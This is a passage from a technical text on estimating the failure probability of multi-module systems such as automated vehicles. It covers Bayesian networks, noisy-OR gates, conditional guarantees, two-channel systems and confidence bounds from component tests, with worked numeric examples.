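A network can have correct tables and still give a badly wrong joint failure probability. In the hard-scene example, suppose the sun is low on one hard mission in five. Each perception channel fails on 47% of those missions and on 2% of the other hard ones, which averages to the table's 11%. The two channels then fail together on 45 missions in 10,000, but the network predicts 13 because it has no node for low sun and treats the channels as independent among all hard missions.

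Counts of joint failures can reveal such a gap. In the earlier example of the three-module vehicle, perception and planning failed together on 60 missions in 10,000, while the hard-scene network predicts 6.5. The vehicle's makers would therefore have reason to look for another shared cause, or to add an arrow from perception to planning for errors passed downstream.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues searched for missing causes more systematically in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). They used the lidar network to pick out surprising scenes, those with an unusually large share of improbable outcomes, which made up about 4% of the test scenes on average. Experts then inspected these scenes and suggested causes. Making traffic density a parent of missed objects reduced the number of surprising scenes by about 25%. Making it a parent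 of occlusion reduced the number of surprising scenes found in a separate test of the occlusion node by about 50%.

The experts rejected another candidate, whether the other vehicle was parked, stopped or moving, because adding it increased the number of surprising scenes by 29%. They couldn't judge the effect of city driving because the data contained only 863 urban points, compared with 199,645 from highways. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still be incomplete. Traffic density might be a proxy for an unidentified third variable.

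Experiments can also miss causes if they change only one condition at a time. Werling and colleagues simulated a test of four conditions that might affect how far away a sensor detects a vehicle. Changing one condition at a time took 100 runs and did not reveal the effect of the vehicle's angle, which mattered only at high speed. Testing all 16 combinations of low and high values took 96 runs and revealed it. Werling and colleagues also advise keeping a weak factor in the network if it affects several redundant channels, because it might still influence the overall risk.

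### Tables with too many entries

Each yes-or-no parent doubles the length of a node's probability table. If ten such conditions affect perception, its table needs 1,024 failure probabilities, and many of the combinations will hardly ever occur in tests. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a camera-based detector on 24,650 labelled people in driving images. Only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector found five. The test images included just one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it.

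A leaky noisy-OR gate needs far fewer numbers. It assumes that each condition $i$, when present, causes a failure with probability $c_i$, independently of the other conditions. A leak $\ell$ covers causes that nobody listed. The module works only if none of these causes a failure, so when the conditions in a set $A$ are present,

$$P(\text{module fails} \mid A) = 1 - (1-\ell)\prod_{i \in A}(1-c_i).$$

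Ten conditions then need 11 numbers. Suppose the leak is 1%, fog causes failures with probability 6% and darkness with probability 5%. On a foggy night, perception fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.94 × 0.95 = 11.6%, which the engineers can calculate without testing fog and darkness together.

A noisy-OR gate can't represent interactions between conditions, such as an angle that is harmful only at high speed, so engineers need the full table for these conditions.

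The leak also fails to account for unlisted common causes, because each module normally has its own leak, independent of the others. Engineers can add a shared leak, a node for unlisted causes that affect several modules at once. It serves the same purpose as the beta factor, and its probability is just as hard to measure.

### Uncertain entries

When data are missing, experts often have to guess. Gansch and colleagues warn that expert estimates of probabilities are prone to bias, so they prefer to have experts draw the graph and to learn the tables from data. Where guesses are unavoidable, a sensitivity analysis can show which ones matter. Here is the effect of doubling individual entries in the hard-scene network:

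| Entry doubled | Both perception channels fail, per 10,000 missions | Three-module vehicle fails, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 339 |
| Share of hard scenes | 25 | 503 |
| Perception failure in hard scenes | 49 | 440 |
| Perception failure in easy scenes | 16 | 428 |

The most important number for the redundant pair is how often perception fails in hard scenes, so additional tests would be most useful for measuring that rate. For the three-module vehicle, the most important number is how often hard scenes occur.

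A credal network replaces point probabilities with intervals. Its output is the lowest and highest failure probability that any allowed set of tables gives. Suppose hard scenes make up between 5% and 20% of missions, and each perception channel fails on between 8% and 15% of hard missions and 1% of easy ones. The two channels fail together most often when both uncertain entries are at their upper ends:

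$$0.2 \times 0.15^2 + 0.8 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.0046.$$

The lower ends give about 0.0004, so the range is 4 to 46 joint failures in 10,000 missions. If tests show that each channel fails on exactly 2% of missions overall, and the failure rate in easy scenes is set to match that figure, the range narrows to between 6 and 30.

The marginals alone allow anything from 0 to 200. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the channels fail independently within each type of scene. The intervals account for uncertainty in the tables but not in the graph, so the true number can fall outside them if the graph omits a common cause.

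Herd and colleagues express uncertainty in a related way by dividing each estimate into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the five detections out of 22 give 21% belief, 71% disbelief and 8% uncertainty. The estimated detection probability is between 21% and 29%, depending on how a prior assumption divides the uncertain 8%. That range reflects only the choice of prior. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which allows for sampling error, runs from about 8% to 45%.

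They argue that a network for a whole system is too hard to build and maintain, so they keep separate estimates for each module in each situation. This makes gaps in the data visible, but they leave combining the modules to future work.

### Changing conditions

Engineers can update a network for a new mix of scenes without retesting the modules. Suppose the three-module vehicle moves to a region where 30% of missions are hard instead of 10%. Changing that one entry raises the vehicle's failure probability from 3.4% to 6.7%. Two redundant perception channels would each fail twice as often as before, but they would fail together nearly three times as often, on 37 missions in 10,000.

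This works only if the modules perform as well in the new region's hard scenes as in the old one's. If most hard scenes were foggy in the old region and are snowy in the new one, the 11% failure probability for perception may no longer hold, and engineers need new tests or a separate node for snow.

Werling and colleagues note that the mix of scenarios may also shift over time, possibly because of automated cars themselves. In their example, a team works around the clock to analyse every emergency manoeuvre that a car in the fleet performs to reach a safe state. If unexpected clusters appear, the company shuts the system down in those areas. A change in the weather or traffic should show up quickly in fleet data, but a change in how often two reliable channels fail together could take years to detect.

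## Guarantees conditional on upstream success

Engineers don't need a model of dependence if they measure each module's failure rate only on missions where every earlier module worked. In the three-module vehicle, planning fails on 1% of all missions, but on only 0.41% of those where perception worked. Multiplying the modules' conditional success rates gives the pipeline's success probability, however the failures depend on each other. But each rate holds only for the upstream modules it was measured with, so replacing one of them means measuring the rate again.

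### The chain rule

Write $W_k$ for the event that module $k$ works. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(W_1 \cap W_2 \cap W_3) = P(W_1)\,P(W_2 \mid W_1)\,P(W_3 \mid W_1 \cap W_2).$$

Suppose each module fails with probability at most $\alpha_k$ given that all the earlier ones worked. Each factor is then at least $1-\alpha_k$, so for $m$ modules

$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{m} (1-\alpha_k).$$

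Li proves this without assuming independence, even though the right-hand side looks like the formula for independent failures. Conditioning each module's guarantee on upstream success accounts for the dependence.

Multiplying conditional success probabilities improves little on the union bound by itself when the modules are reliable. With conditional failure limits of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, it lowers the bound from 3.5% to 3.465%. The gain is substantial only when the limits are large or there are many of them. The union bound guaranteed nothing in the earlier example of four components that each succeed 75% of the time. If each succeeds at least 75% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the chain rule guarantees an overall success probability of at least 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

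The larger gain comes from conditional rates that are lower than the marginal ones. Take the vehicle with the overlaps measured earlier, and suppose again that all three modules fail together on 5 missions in 10,000:

| Module | Missions where all earlier modules worked | Failures on those missions | Conditional failure rate | Marginal failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 2% |
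| Planning | 9,800 | 40 | 0.41% | 1% |
| Control | 9,760 | 25 | 0.26% | 0.5% |

Multiplying the conditional success rates gives 0.9735, which is exact because the vehicle fails on 265 of 10,000 missions. Adding the conditional failure rates would give 2.66%, so almost all of the improvement on 3.5% comes from the lower conditional rates.

### Why marginal guarantees are not enough

For two modules, the conditional rate is

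$$P(F_2 \mid W_1) = \frac{p_2 - P(F_1 \cap F_2)}{1 - p_1}.$$

Planning's failure rate given that perception worked is lower than $p_2$ only if the two modules fail together more often than independence predicts. If they never failed together, planning would fail on 1.02% of the missions where perception worked, slightly more than its marginal rate.

With only the marginals, the most we can say is that the conditional rate is at most $p_2/(1-p_1)$. Putting that into the chain rule gives

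$$1 - (1-p_1)\left(1 - \frac{p_2}{1-p_1}\right) = p_1 + p_2,$$

which is the union bound again.

The guarantees in Li's security pipeline come from conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible answers. Held-out labelled examples determine how large the sets must be to contain the right answer with, say, 95% probability. That probability is an average over all inputs, including those on which an earlier step failed, so it may be lower on the inputs where the earlier step succeeded. If two steps each had a 95% guarantee, and the second step's also held whenever the first succeeded, the chain rule would lower the bound on the probability that either fails from 10% to 9.75%. Li points out that ordinary conformal prediction doesn't provide this conditional guarantee, but did not check whether it held in the pipeline.

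One remedy is to fix the first step's threshold using separate data, then calibrate the second step only on examples that the first step got right. The second step's guarantee is then conditional on the first step's success, as the chain rule requires.

### What to test

To measure planning's failure rate conditional on perception's success, engineers have to run perception, keep the missions where it met its contract, and give planning the output perception produced on them. Testing planning on perfect maps leaves out the errors that the contract allows. If it allows errors of 30 cm, planning has to cope with them. Testing on all missions measures a different rate, because it includes missions where perception failed, and planning fails on 30% of those.

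The tests need not all use the same missions. Engineers could test perception on 10,000 missions and planning on a random 2,000 of those where perception worked. If they later replace the control module, they usually have to retest only that module.

Replacing the perception module invalidates the conditional failure rates of every module downstream, even if the new module is better. Suppose a new perception module fails on 100 missions instead of 200, because it handles half of the missions the old one failed on. Planning used to fail on 60 of those 200. If it failed because the scenes were hard for planning too, it will still fail on about 30 of the 100 that perception now handles. Planning's conditional failure rate then rises from 0.41% to 0.71%, and the two modules fail on 170 missions in total, whereas the old rate would give 140. If perception's errors had caused those 60 planning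 failures, the conditional rate would hardly change, and only a new test can show which explanation is right.

Bensalem and colleagues make the same point about agents that run on language models. If someone replaces the model, the contracts can stay the same, but their probabilities have to be estimated again from new runs.

A guarantee can fail completely when the inputs change. Li took classifiers calibrated on one dataset and ran them on network traffic from another. In all 12 tests, the prediction sets missed the right answer every time, even though the classifier's top answer was still right up to 78% of the time. The classifiers' confidence had fallen so far that 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. An operator could notice empty sets without knowing the right answers, but there may be no such warning when a planning module receives slightly different maps.

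### ScenicProver's composition rules

ScenicProver, the verification tool introduced at the start, has several rules for combining contracts. Three of them matter most here:

- Refinement: if a proof shows that one contract implies another, the second holds at least as often as the first.
- Composition: if two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$.
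- Weak merge: if a guarantee holds with probability at least $p_1$ when some condition $A$ is true, and at least $p_2$ when it is false, it holds overall with probability at least $p_1P(A) + p_2(1-P(A))$.

The composition rule is the union bound, which can be as tight as the chain rule if each contract assumes that everything upstream worked, because no mission then breaks more than one contract. Planning would break such a contract on 40 missions in 10,000 instead of 100, and adding perception's 200 gives the exact total of 240.

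Weak merge uses conditional guarantees directly, though the condition is usually about the environment. In the emergency-braking example, a radar's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and a laser sensor's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate in clear weather. A camera has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings, so if two are accurate, the median is too. Both guarantees apply in about 35% of the simulated scenes. Vin and colleagues proved the perception contract for those scenes and used eight hours of simulation for the rest.

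Perception's contract then held with probability at least 95.59%. The actuator's contract had an assumed probability of 99%, so the composition rule gave 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59% for the whole car. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same simulation time gave 91.55%. If the actuator's 99% had been conditional on upstream success, the chain rule would have given 94.63%. That gain of 0.04 percentage points is much smaller than the gain from splitting the scenes.

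The second example was a drone that flies along a wall in wind. The sensors and actuators were within their rated conditions in 53% of scenes, so only the other 47% needed simulation. The lower bound on the drone's success probability rose from 99.61% to 99.81% for the same eight hours.

These results require a proof that the module contracts imply the system contract, and the rules for combining confidence levels treat separate pieces of evidence as independent. The practical version of weak merge also needs a proof for one side of the split. The proofs here assume that the manufacturers' guarantees hold, and the test results apply to the simulated system. If real radars broke their guarantee on wide cars, the 94.59% could be too high, and more simulation of the other scenes wouldn't reveal the error.

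### The care-home robot

Conditional figures can look much better than marginal ones, so it is worth checking that they describe the same system. For the care-home robot of Bensalem and colleagues, the three layers' marginal probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 guaranteed an overall success probability of only 0.770. The paper then supposes that the first layer filters out plans that would cause trouble later. The second layer succeeds with probability 0.94 when the first has, and the third with probability 0.96 when both have:

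$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857.$$

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs conflict with other figures in the same example. If the second layer succeeds 90% of the time overall and 94% of the time when the first succeeds, the two must fail together with probability 0.043. Elsewhere, the paper sets the probability of joint failure at 0.02 for each pair of layers and 0.004 for all three. With those figures, the conditional success probabilities are 0.916 and 0.949, and the overall success probability is 0.826.

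The paper also gives 0.830 as a lower bound on success based on the overlaps, which can't be right if the exact figure is 0.826. Subtracting every overlap gives a lower bound on failure, so 0.830 is an upper bound on success.

Bensalem and colleagues say that all the figures are illustrative and that the benefit of filtering has to be measured. If measurement gave the second layer a conditional probability of 0.90 instead of 0.94, the product would fall from 0.857 to 0.821.

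They also argue that the conditional probabilities are well defined only if each layer reaches its verdict before the next one starts. That seems too strong, because an engineer can check after a run which contracts held and calculate any conditional frequency. Running the layers one after another does make it much easier to test each layer on the right inputs.

### Combining confidence while the system runs

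A proof of safety usually rests on assumptions, such as limits on sensor noise, which a system can try to check while it runs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds. If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply them.

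The product requires the assumptions to be conditionally independent given the combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues call this conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations. Their claim is true when safety needs at least one assumption to hold, as with redundant sensors. When safety needs both, as in their two case studies, a shared cause tends to make the product too low, which is the safe direction, but the product is too high if the assumptions tend to fail at different times.

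The two case studies were a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay within range of a pipeline, sometimes with a stuck fin. Neural networks controlled both. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a safe case than to an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Overconfidence is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes in any of ten confidence bands.

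| Monitor | Car, ranking score | Car, overconfidence | Underwater vehicle, ranking score | Underwater vehicle, overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 46 points | 0.80 | 32 points |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 44 points | 0.66 | 32 points |
| Product | 0.78 | 18 points | 0.82 | 18 points |
| Logistic regression on joint data | 0.76 | none | 0.83 | 14 points |

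The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, but it was overconfident by 18 points, so it can serve as a warning signal but not as a guarantee. Calibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car. Logistic regression was less overconfident in both cases, but it needs data on both monitors and both assumptions from the same runs, which independently developed monitors may not have.

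### A channel that may be perfect

Two redundant channels need a different kind of conditioning, because the system fails only when both do. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A that certainly has faults and a channel B that is simple and thoroughly analysed enough that it might have none. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail in operation, however long it runs, counting only failures that matter to the system's safety case.

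Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a mission and $\pi$ the probability that B is not perfect. Splitting on whether B is perfect gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = (1-\pi) \times 0 \;+\; \pi \times P(\text{both fail} \mid B \text{ not perfect}) \;\le\; \pi\, p_A.$$

The first term is zero because a perfect B never fails. For the second, we assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that both fail is then the probability that A fails. This is still $p_A$ because whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its software and can't vary with the difficulty of the mission. Fog, for example, can make both channels fail together without changing whether B's software is perfect.

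If channel A fails on 2% of missions and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a mission is at most 0.2%, or 20 missions in 10,000. A's failure rate alone would give a bound of 200. The bound of 20 is an average over the possibilities that B is perfect and that it is imperfect. If every car in a fleet runs the same B, the two channels will never fail together if B is perfect, but may fail together on up to 200 missions in 10,000 if it is imperfect.

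The main objection is that a value for $\pi$ is hard to justify. Testing alone can't establish perfection, because a channel that fails once in ten million missions would almost certainly pass 10,000 tests. There is also no large set of comparable programs with known lifetime records from which to estimate the share that were perfect. The value therefore comes mostly from expert judgement about the design, the proofs and the analysis.

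Uncertainty about $p_A$ and $\pi$ can reintroduce dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, note that the product bound holds at the "aleatory" level, that is, for given values of $p_A$ and $\pi$. Suppose the assessors think there is an even chance that the shared requirements were flawed. If they were, $p_A$ is 3% and $\pi$ is 18%; if not, they are 1% and 2%. The averages are still 2% and 10%, but the average of the product is 0.28%, so multiplying the averages, which gives 0.2%, understates the bound.

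In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues require only a "quasi-perfect" channel, one whose failure rate is tiny but may not be zero. If B's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\pi$, the same reasoning gives a bound of $\varepsilon + \pi p_A$. A claim that B fails at most once in a million missions is easier to defend than one that it never fails, and it adds almost nothing to the bound here.

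The argument doesn't suit a pair of neural networks, since nobody could plausibly call either one perfect. A better candidate for B is something like the braking filter in ScenicProver's example, which brakes fully whenever the reported distance is too short. Vin and colleagues proved that it always does. But the filter gets the distance from perception, and if the distance is wrong, a perfect filter won't prevent the crash.

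## Combining confidence levels from separate tests

If each of three module bounds holds with 95% confidence, we can be only 85% confident that all three hold, unless we know something about how the tests relate to each other. So there are two kinds of dependence to consider, because modules can fail on the same missions and their test results can be misleading at the same time.

Suppose two perception channels always fail on the same missions, but engineers test each channel on its own random sample of missions. The failures are completely dependent, but the test results are independent, because a lucky sample for one channel doesn't make a lucky sample for the other more likely. If the engineers test both channels on the same sample, both channels fail the same number of times, so their confidence bounds are either both right or both wrong.

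### A statement with two probabilities

The statement "with 95% confidence, perception fails on at most 1% of missions" contains two probabilities. The 1% is an upper bound on the failure rate in future missions, while the 95% refers to the test procedure. If engineers repeated the whole test campaign many times, at least 95% of the bounds they calculated would be at or above the true failure rate. They can't tell whether a particular campaign produced a bound that is too low.

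The standard bound of this kind is due to Clopper and Pearson (1934). If a module fails on $k$ of $n$ test missions, the upper bound at confidence $1-\beta$ is the failure rate $u$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\beta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \beta.$$

For example, 12 failures in 1,600 trials give an observed rate of 0.75% and a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.21% (Scholz, 2007, *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*).

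To see why the bound works, suppose the true rate is $p$. The bound is below $p$ only when the test produces so few failures that a count that low or lower has probability less than $\beta$. Let $k$ be the largest such count. The bound is wrong only if the test produces $k$ or fewer failures, which happens with probability less than $\beta$.

Statisticians call the bound exact because its derivation uses no approximation, but its true confidence equals 95% only at certain failure rates and is higher at the others. Some alternatives give shorter intervals whose true confidence varies around 95%, but Scholz prefers the conservative version for rare events such as accidents.

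With no failures, the bound is about $\ln(1/\beta)/n$, which at 95% confidence is the $3/n$ used earlier for joint failures. A common shortcut is to pretend the next mission will fail and quote $1/(n+1)$. Scholz calculates that this is only a 63% confidence bound.

The stated confidence also depends on how the engineers ran the test. The missions must be independent and representative of real use, and someone must notice every failure. The engineers should fix the number of missions in advance, since stopping when the results look good can make the bound too low. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative bounds for failure-free tests when their independence is in doubt.

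### Adding up the chances of error

Suppose module $k$'s bound is wrong with probability at most $\beta_k$. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the $\beta_k$. All the bounds therefore hold together with probability at least

$$1 - \sum_k \beta_k,$$

however the tests are related. If the test sets are independent, the probability is at least $\prod_k (1-\beta_k)$. For three bounds at 95%, the sum gives 85% and the product gives 85.7%.

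Assuming that the test sets are independent barely changes the bounds. For an overall confidence of 95%, each of the three bounds needs 98.33% confidence under the sum rule and 98.30% under the product rule, which uses independence. With failure-free tests, the product rule lowers each bound from $4.09/n$ to $4.08/n$.

ScenicProver uses the product rule because it assumes that all pieces of evidence are independent. In the emergency-braking example, Vin and colleagues multiply 99.9% confidence in the perception bound by 99.9% confidence in the actuator bound and report 99.8%. The sum rule's result would be lower by only one in a million. A bigger danger is a flaw that affects several tests, such as an inaccurate simulator, because it makes the individual 99.9% levels wrong and neither rule corrects them.

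Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the sum rule. Their shield blocks actions that could be unsafe given possible perception errors, for example when a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to follow the runway centreline. The shield relies on estimates of how often perception gives each possible output in each true state. Scarbro and Mangal put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each of these probabilities and divide the total chance of error among the intervals. The product rule would be hard to justify because the intervals for one state come from the same samples, so a higher count for one output leaves fewer samples for the others.

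Dividing the error among many intervals widens each one only moderately. With 100 intervals and 95% overall confidence, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.05%. For an output that never occurred in $n$ samples, the upper end of the interval is then $8.3/n$, compared with $3.7/n$ for a single 95% interval. Scarbro and Mangal note that a joint confidence region for all the probabilities could be tighter.

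### What separate bounds cost

Suppose a vehicle has three modules in series, each of which has passed $n$ tests without a failure, and we want to bound the vehicle's failure probability with 95% confidence. Dividing the 5% equally gives each module's bound a 1-in-60 chance of being wrong, so each bound is $\ln 60/n = 4.09/n$. The bound for the vehicle is their sum, $12.3/n$. If the whole vehicle had instead completed $n$ missions without a failure, the bound would be $\ln 20/n = 3.0/n$. Showing that the vehicle fails on at most one mission in 1,000 would therefore take about 12,300 tests of each module or 3,000 missions with the whole vehicle.

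The sum is high because it allows all three modules to be at their upper limits at once. A module that failed on $4.09/n$ of missions would have a 1 in 60 chance of passing all $n$ of its tests. If the three campaigns were independent, three such modules would have a 1 in 216,000 chance of all passing. The clean record is therefore strong evidence against all three failure rates being that high, but bounds calculated separately for each module don't use it.

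### Pooling the test campaigns

Testing the whole system is sometimes impractical. For reliability testing at two British nuclear power stations, Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, engineers could get the hardware for only one component of the computerised protection system. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) shows how to combine failure-free tests of separate components without calculating a bound for each component.

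If module $i$ fails with probability $q_i$ and the campaigns are independent, all the tests pass with probability $\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i}$. Their confidence region keeps every combination of failure rates for which

$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i} \ge \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ = 5%, the true rates are outside this region only if the chance of a clean record was below 5%. So if the engineers claim a bound only after a clean record, they make a false claim with probability below 5%.

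Since $1-q \le e^{-q}$, every combination in the region satisfies

$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln(1/\alpha).$$

With $n$ tests per module, the failure rates add up to at most $3.0/n$. By Boole's inequality, a series system can't fail more often than that, however its module failures depend on each other. The only independence assumed is between the test campaigns.

That assumption matters here, unlike in the product rule. If the campaigns might be related in some unknown way, a clean record still gives a bound of $9.0/n$. For the system to fail more often than that, at least one module's failure rate would have to exceed $3.0/n$, and that module alone would have had less than a 5% chance of passing its tests. The options for three modules in series are:

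| Method, after $n$ tests without a failure | Dependence between campaigns | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, added | Any | $12.3/n$ |
| Joint clean record | Any | $9.0/n$ |
| Pooled confidence region | Independent | $3.0/n$ |
| End-to-end test | Not applicable | $3.0/n$ |

For systems that aren't purely series, the bound depends on the minimal cuts. Add up the tests of the modules in each cut, and let $N_{\min}$ be the smallest total. Now score each mission $n_i$ points for every module $i$ that fails on it. The average score is $\sum_i n_i q_i$, which is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Every system failure involves all the modules in at least one cut, so it scores at least $N_{\min}$. Therefore

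$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_{\min}}.$$

For two redundant channels, engineers can add together the tests of both channels. If each channel passes 1,500 tests, the pair fails on at most 0.1% of missions, the same bound as from 3,000 tests of the pair. This bound allows for the worst case, in which the channels always fail together and a test of either one could have revealed the shared fault. If the engineers knew that the channels failed independently, the same tests would lower the bound to one in a million.

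The formula also helps with planning tests. Bishop and Povyakalo consider how to divide 3,000 tests among three components, one in series with a redundant pair. Giving each component 1,000 tests yields a bound of 0.3%. Giving the single component 1,500 and the other two 750 each lowers the bound to 0.2%.

In one of their results, the tests support a weaker bound for diverse software than for identical software, although the diverse system may well fail less often. With 1,000 tests for each of three channels and a two-out-of-three vote, the bound is 0.15% if the channels run different software and 0.1% if they run identical software. Identical programs fail together, so any of the 3,000 tests could reveal a fault. Different programs might have a fault that only two of them share, and then only 2,000 tests could reveal it.

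### Buehler's method

If some tests fail, the engineers need a rule for comparing results, such as whether two planning failures are better or worse evidence than one perception failure and two control failures. Buehler (1957), in *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters*, first ordered the possible results, then looked for the shortest valid intervals consistent with that order.

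The upper bound on the system failure probability is the highest value at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability above $\alpha$. For a single module with results ordered by the number of failures, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For several modules with no observed failures, "at least as good" means that every test passes, which leads to Bishop and Povyakalo's region.

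*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Zhaohui Li, 2026) proves that no valid bound that respects the chosen order can be tighter than Buehler's. (This is not the Li who studied the security pipeline.) In one example, two components in series pass all their tests, six for one and eight for the other. At 90% confidence, Buehler's method guarantees a system reliability of 68.1%, whereas combining separate limits for the two components guarantees only 41.7%. The example assumes that the components fail independently, but allowing any dependence would lower the 68.1% only to 67.9%.

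For the three-module vehicle, suppose the makers test each module on its own 10,000 missions and find the expected 200, 100 and 50 failures. The observed failure rates add up to 3.5%. Adding separate upper limits for the three modules gives 4.2%. If the makers instead order the possible results by total number of failures, the total of 350 behaves almost like a single count, and the upper limit on the sum of the rates is about 3.8%. Pooling therefore cuts the margin for sampling error by more than half, from 0.7 to about 0.3 percentage points.

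The calculation searches all possible module failure rates for the worst system that is still plausible. If the search stops too early, it misses the worst case and overstates the system's reliability. In Zhaohui Li's example, a search might stop at two components that are each 85% reliable and report a system reliability of 72.25%. If the true reliabilities are 80% and 90%, the system is only 72% reliable, yet all the tests pass 11.3% of the time, so the supposed 90% guarantee would be wrong more than 10% of the time. Li's algorithm avoids this by keeping a proven limit on every region it hasn't ruled out, so it can stop at any point with a valid answer. The current implementation handles at most two components.

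### The average pipeline and the deployed one

Some guarantees average over the data used to build the system. In the security pipeline, calibration data set the thresholds for each step, so a different random sample would have produced a slightly different pipeline. Li writes $\Theta$ for all the randomness in training and calibration, and $R(\theta)$ for the failure probability of the pipeline that results when $\Theta = \theta$. The marginal risk is the average over all the pipelines that might have resulted:

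$$R_{\text{marg}} = E[R(\Theta)].$$

The pipeline's 10% guarantee, described earlier, limits only $R_{\text{marg}}$, not the realized-chain risk $R(\theta)$ of the pipeline that someone deploys. In an extreme case, if one calibration sample in ten produced a pipeline that always fails and the other nine produced perfect ones, the average risk would still be 10%.

The failure rate of conformal prediction varies much less than that. For a single step calibrated on 1,000 examples with a target failure rate of 5%, the realized rate typically has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across calibration sets. But if a whole fleet runs the same pipeline, an unlucky calibration affects every vehicle, and the lower failure rates of other pipelines that might have been built don't offset it.

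Li bounds $R(\theta)$ by auditing the finished pipeline on new data. If the upper limits on the module failure rates are wrong with probability at most $\delta_p$, and the lower limits on the overlaps are wrong with probability at most $\delta_q$, the certificate described earlier holds with confidence $1-\delta_p-\delta_q$. Li adds the two error probabilities because both sets of limits come from the same audit. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide the error allowance for their linear-program guarantee in the same way.

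### Turning confidence into a single probability

A wider safety case often needs a single number for each module rather than a failure rate with a confidence level. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derive a conservative number in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treating confidence as an expert's degree of belief. A test's confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct result, so it is not automatically a degree of belief. But if an expert initially considered all failure rates equally likely, their degree of belief after a test with no failures would almost equal the confidence level.

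Suppose the expert has confidence $1-x$ that the failure rate is at most $y$. The probability of failure on the next mission is the average failure rate over the expert's beliefs. In the worst case, the rate is exactly $y$ with probability $1-x$, and the system always fails with probability $x$. Therefore

$$P(\text{failure on the next mission}) \le (1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

For a series system, the sum of these figures for the modules is an upper bound on the system's figure, because averages add even if the expert's doubts about different modules are related. Multiplying the figures for two redundant channels is still unsafe, because the same doubt might apply to both.

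The formula treats $x$ and $y$ symmetrically, but $x$ is usually far larger. If an expert is 95% confident after 3,000 failure-free missions that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the formula gives 5.1%. At the same confidence, 30,000 failure-free missions would lower the result only to 5.01%, because the 5% doubt remains.

Bishop and colleagues had seen informal reasoning of this kind in the licensing of Sizewell B. The assessors seemed reasonably confident that the protection system's failure probability was below 10⁻⁴, so they claimed 10⁻³ and treated it as certain. By the formula, this step requires 99.91% confidence in the 10⁻⁴ bound.

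The same test data can support a weaker claim at higher confidence. After $n$ failure-free missions, $y$ is about $\ln(1/x)/n$, and $x+y$ is smallest when $x = 1/n$. For 3,000 missions, this gives 99.97% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.27%, and $x+y$ drops from 5.1% to 0.30%. Minimizing $x+y$ is one way to balance the risk in the failure rate against the risk that the bound is wrong, a problem on which Scholz had found no research in 2007.

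Even 0.30% is pessimistic, because it comes from assuming that the system fails on every mission if the bound is wrong. Such a system would have failed its first test. The expert who started with all rates equally likely would get about 0.03% by using the full distribution of beliefs.

New evidence quickly reduces the pessimism. With 99% confidence in a rate of at most 0.05%, the worst-case figure is 1.05% before any further tests and 0.057% after 50 new failure-free demands. But it never falls below 0.05%, because the worst case puts the full 99% at exactly that rate. A lower figure requires a further belief, such as some probability that the system has no faults. If that probability is 50%, the figure falls to 0.019% after 1,000 failure-free demands.
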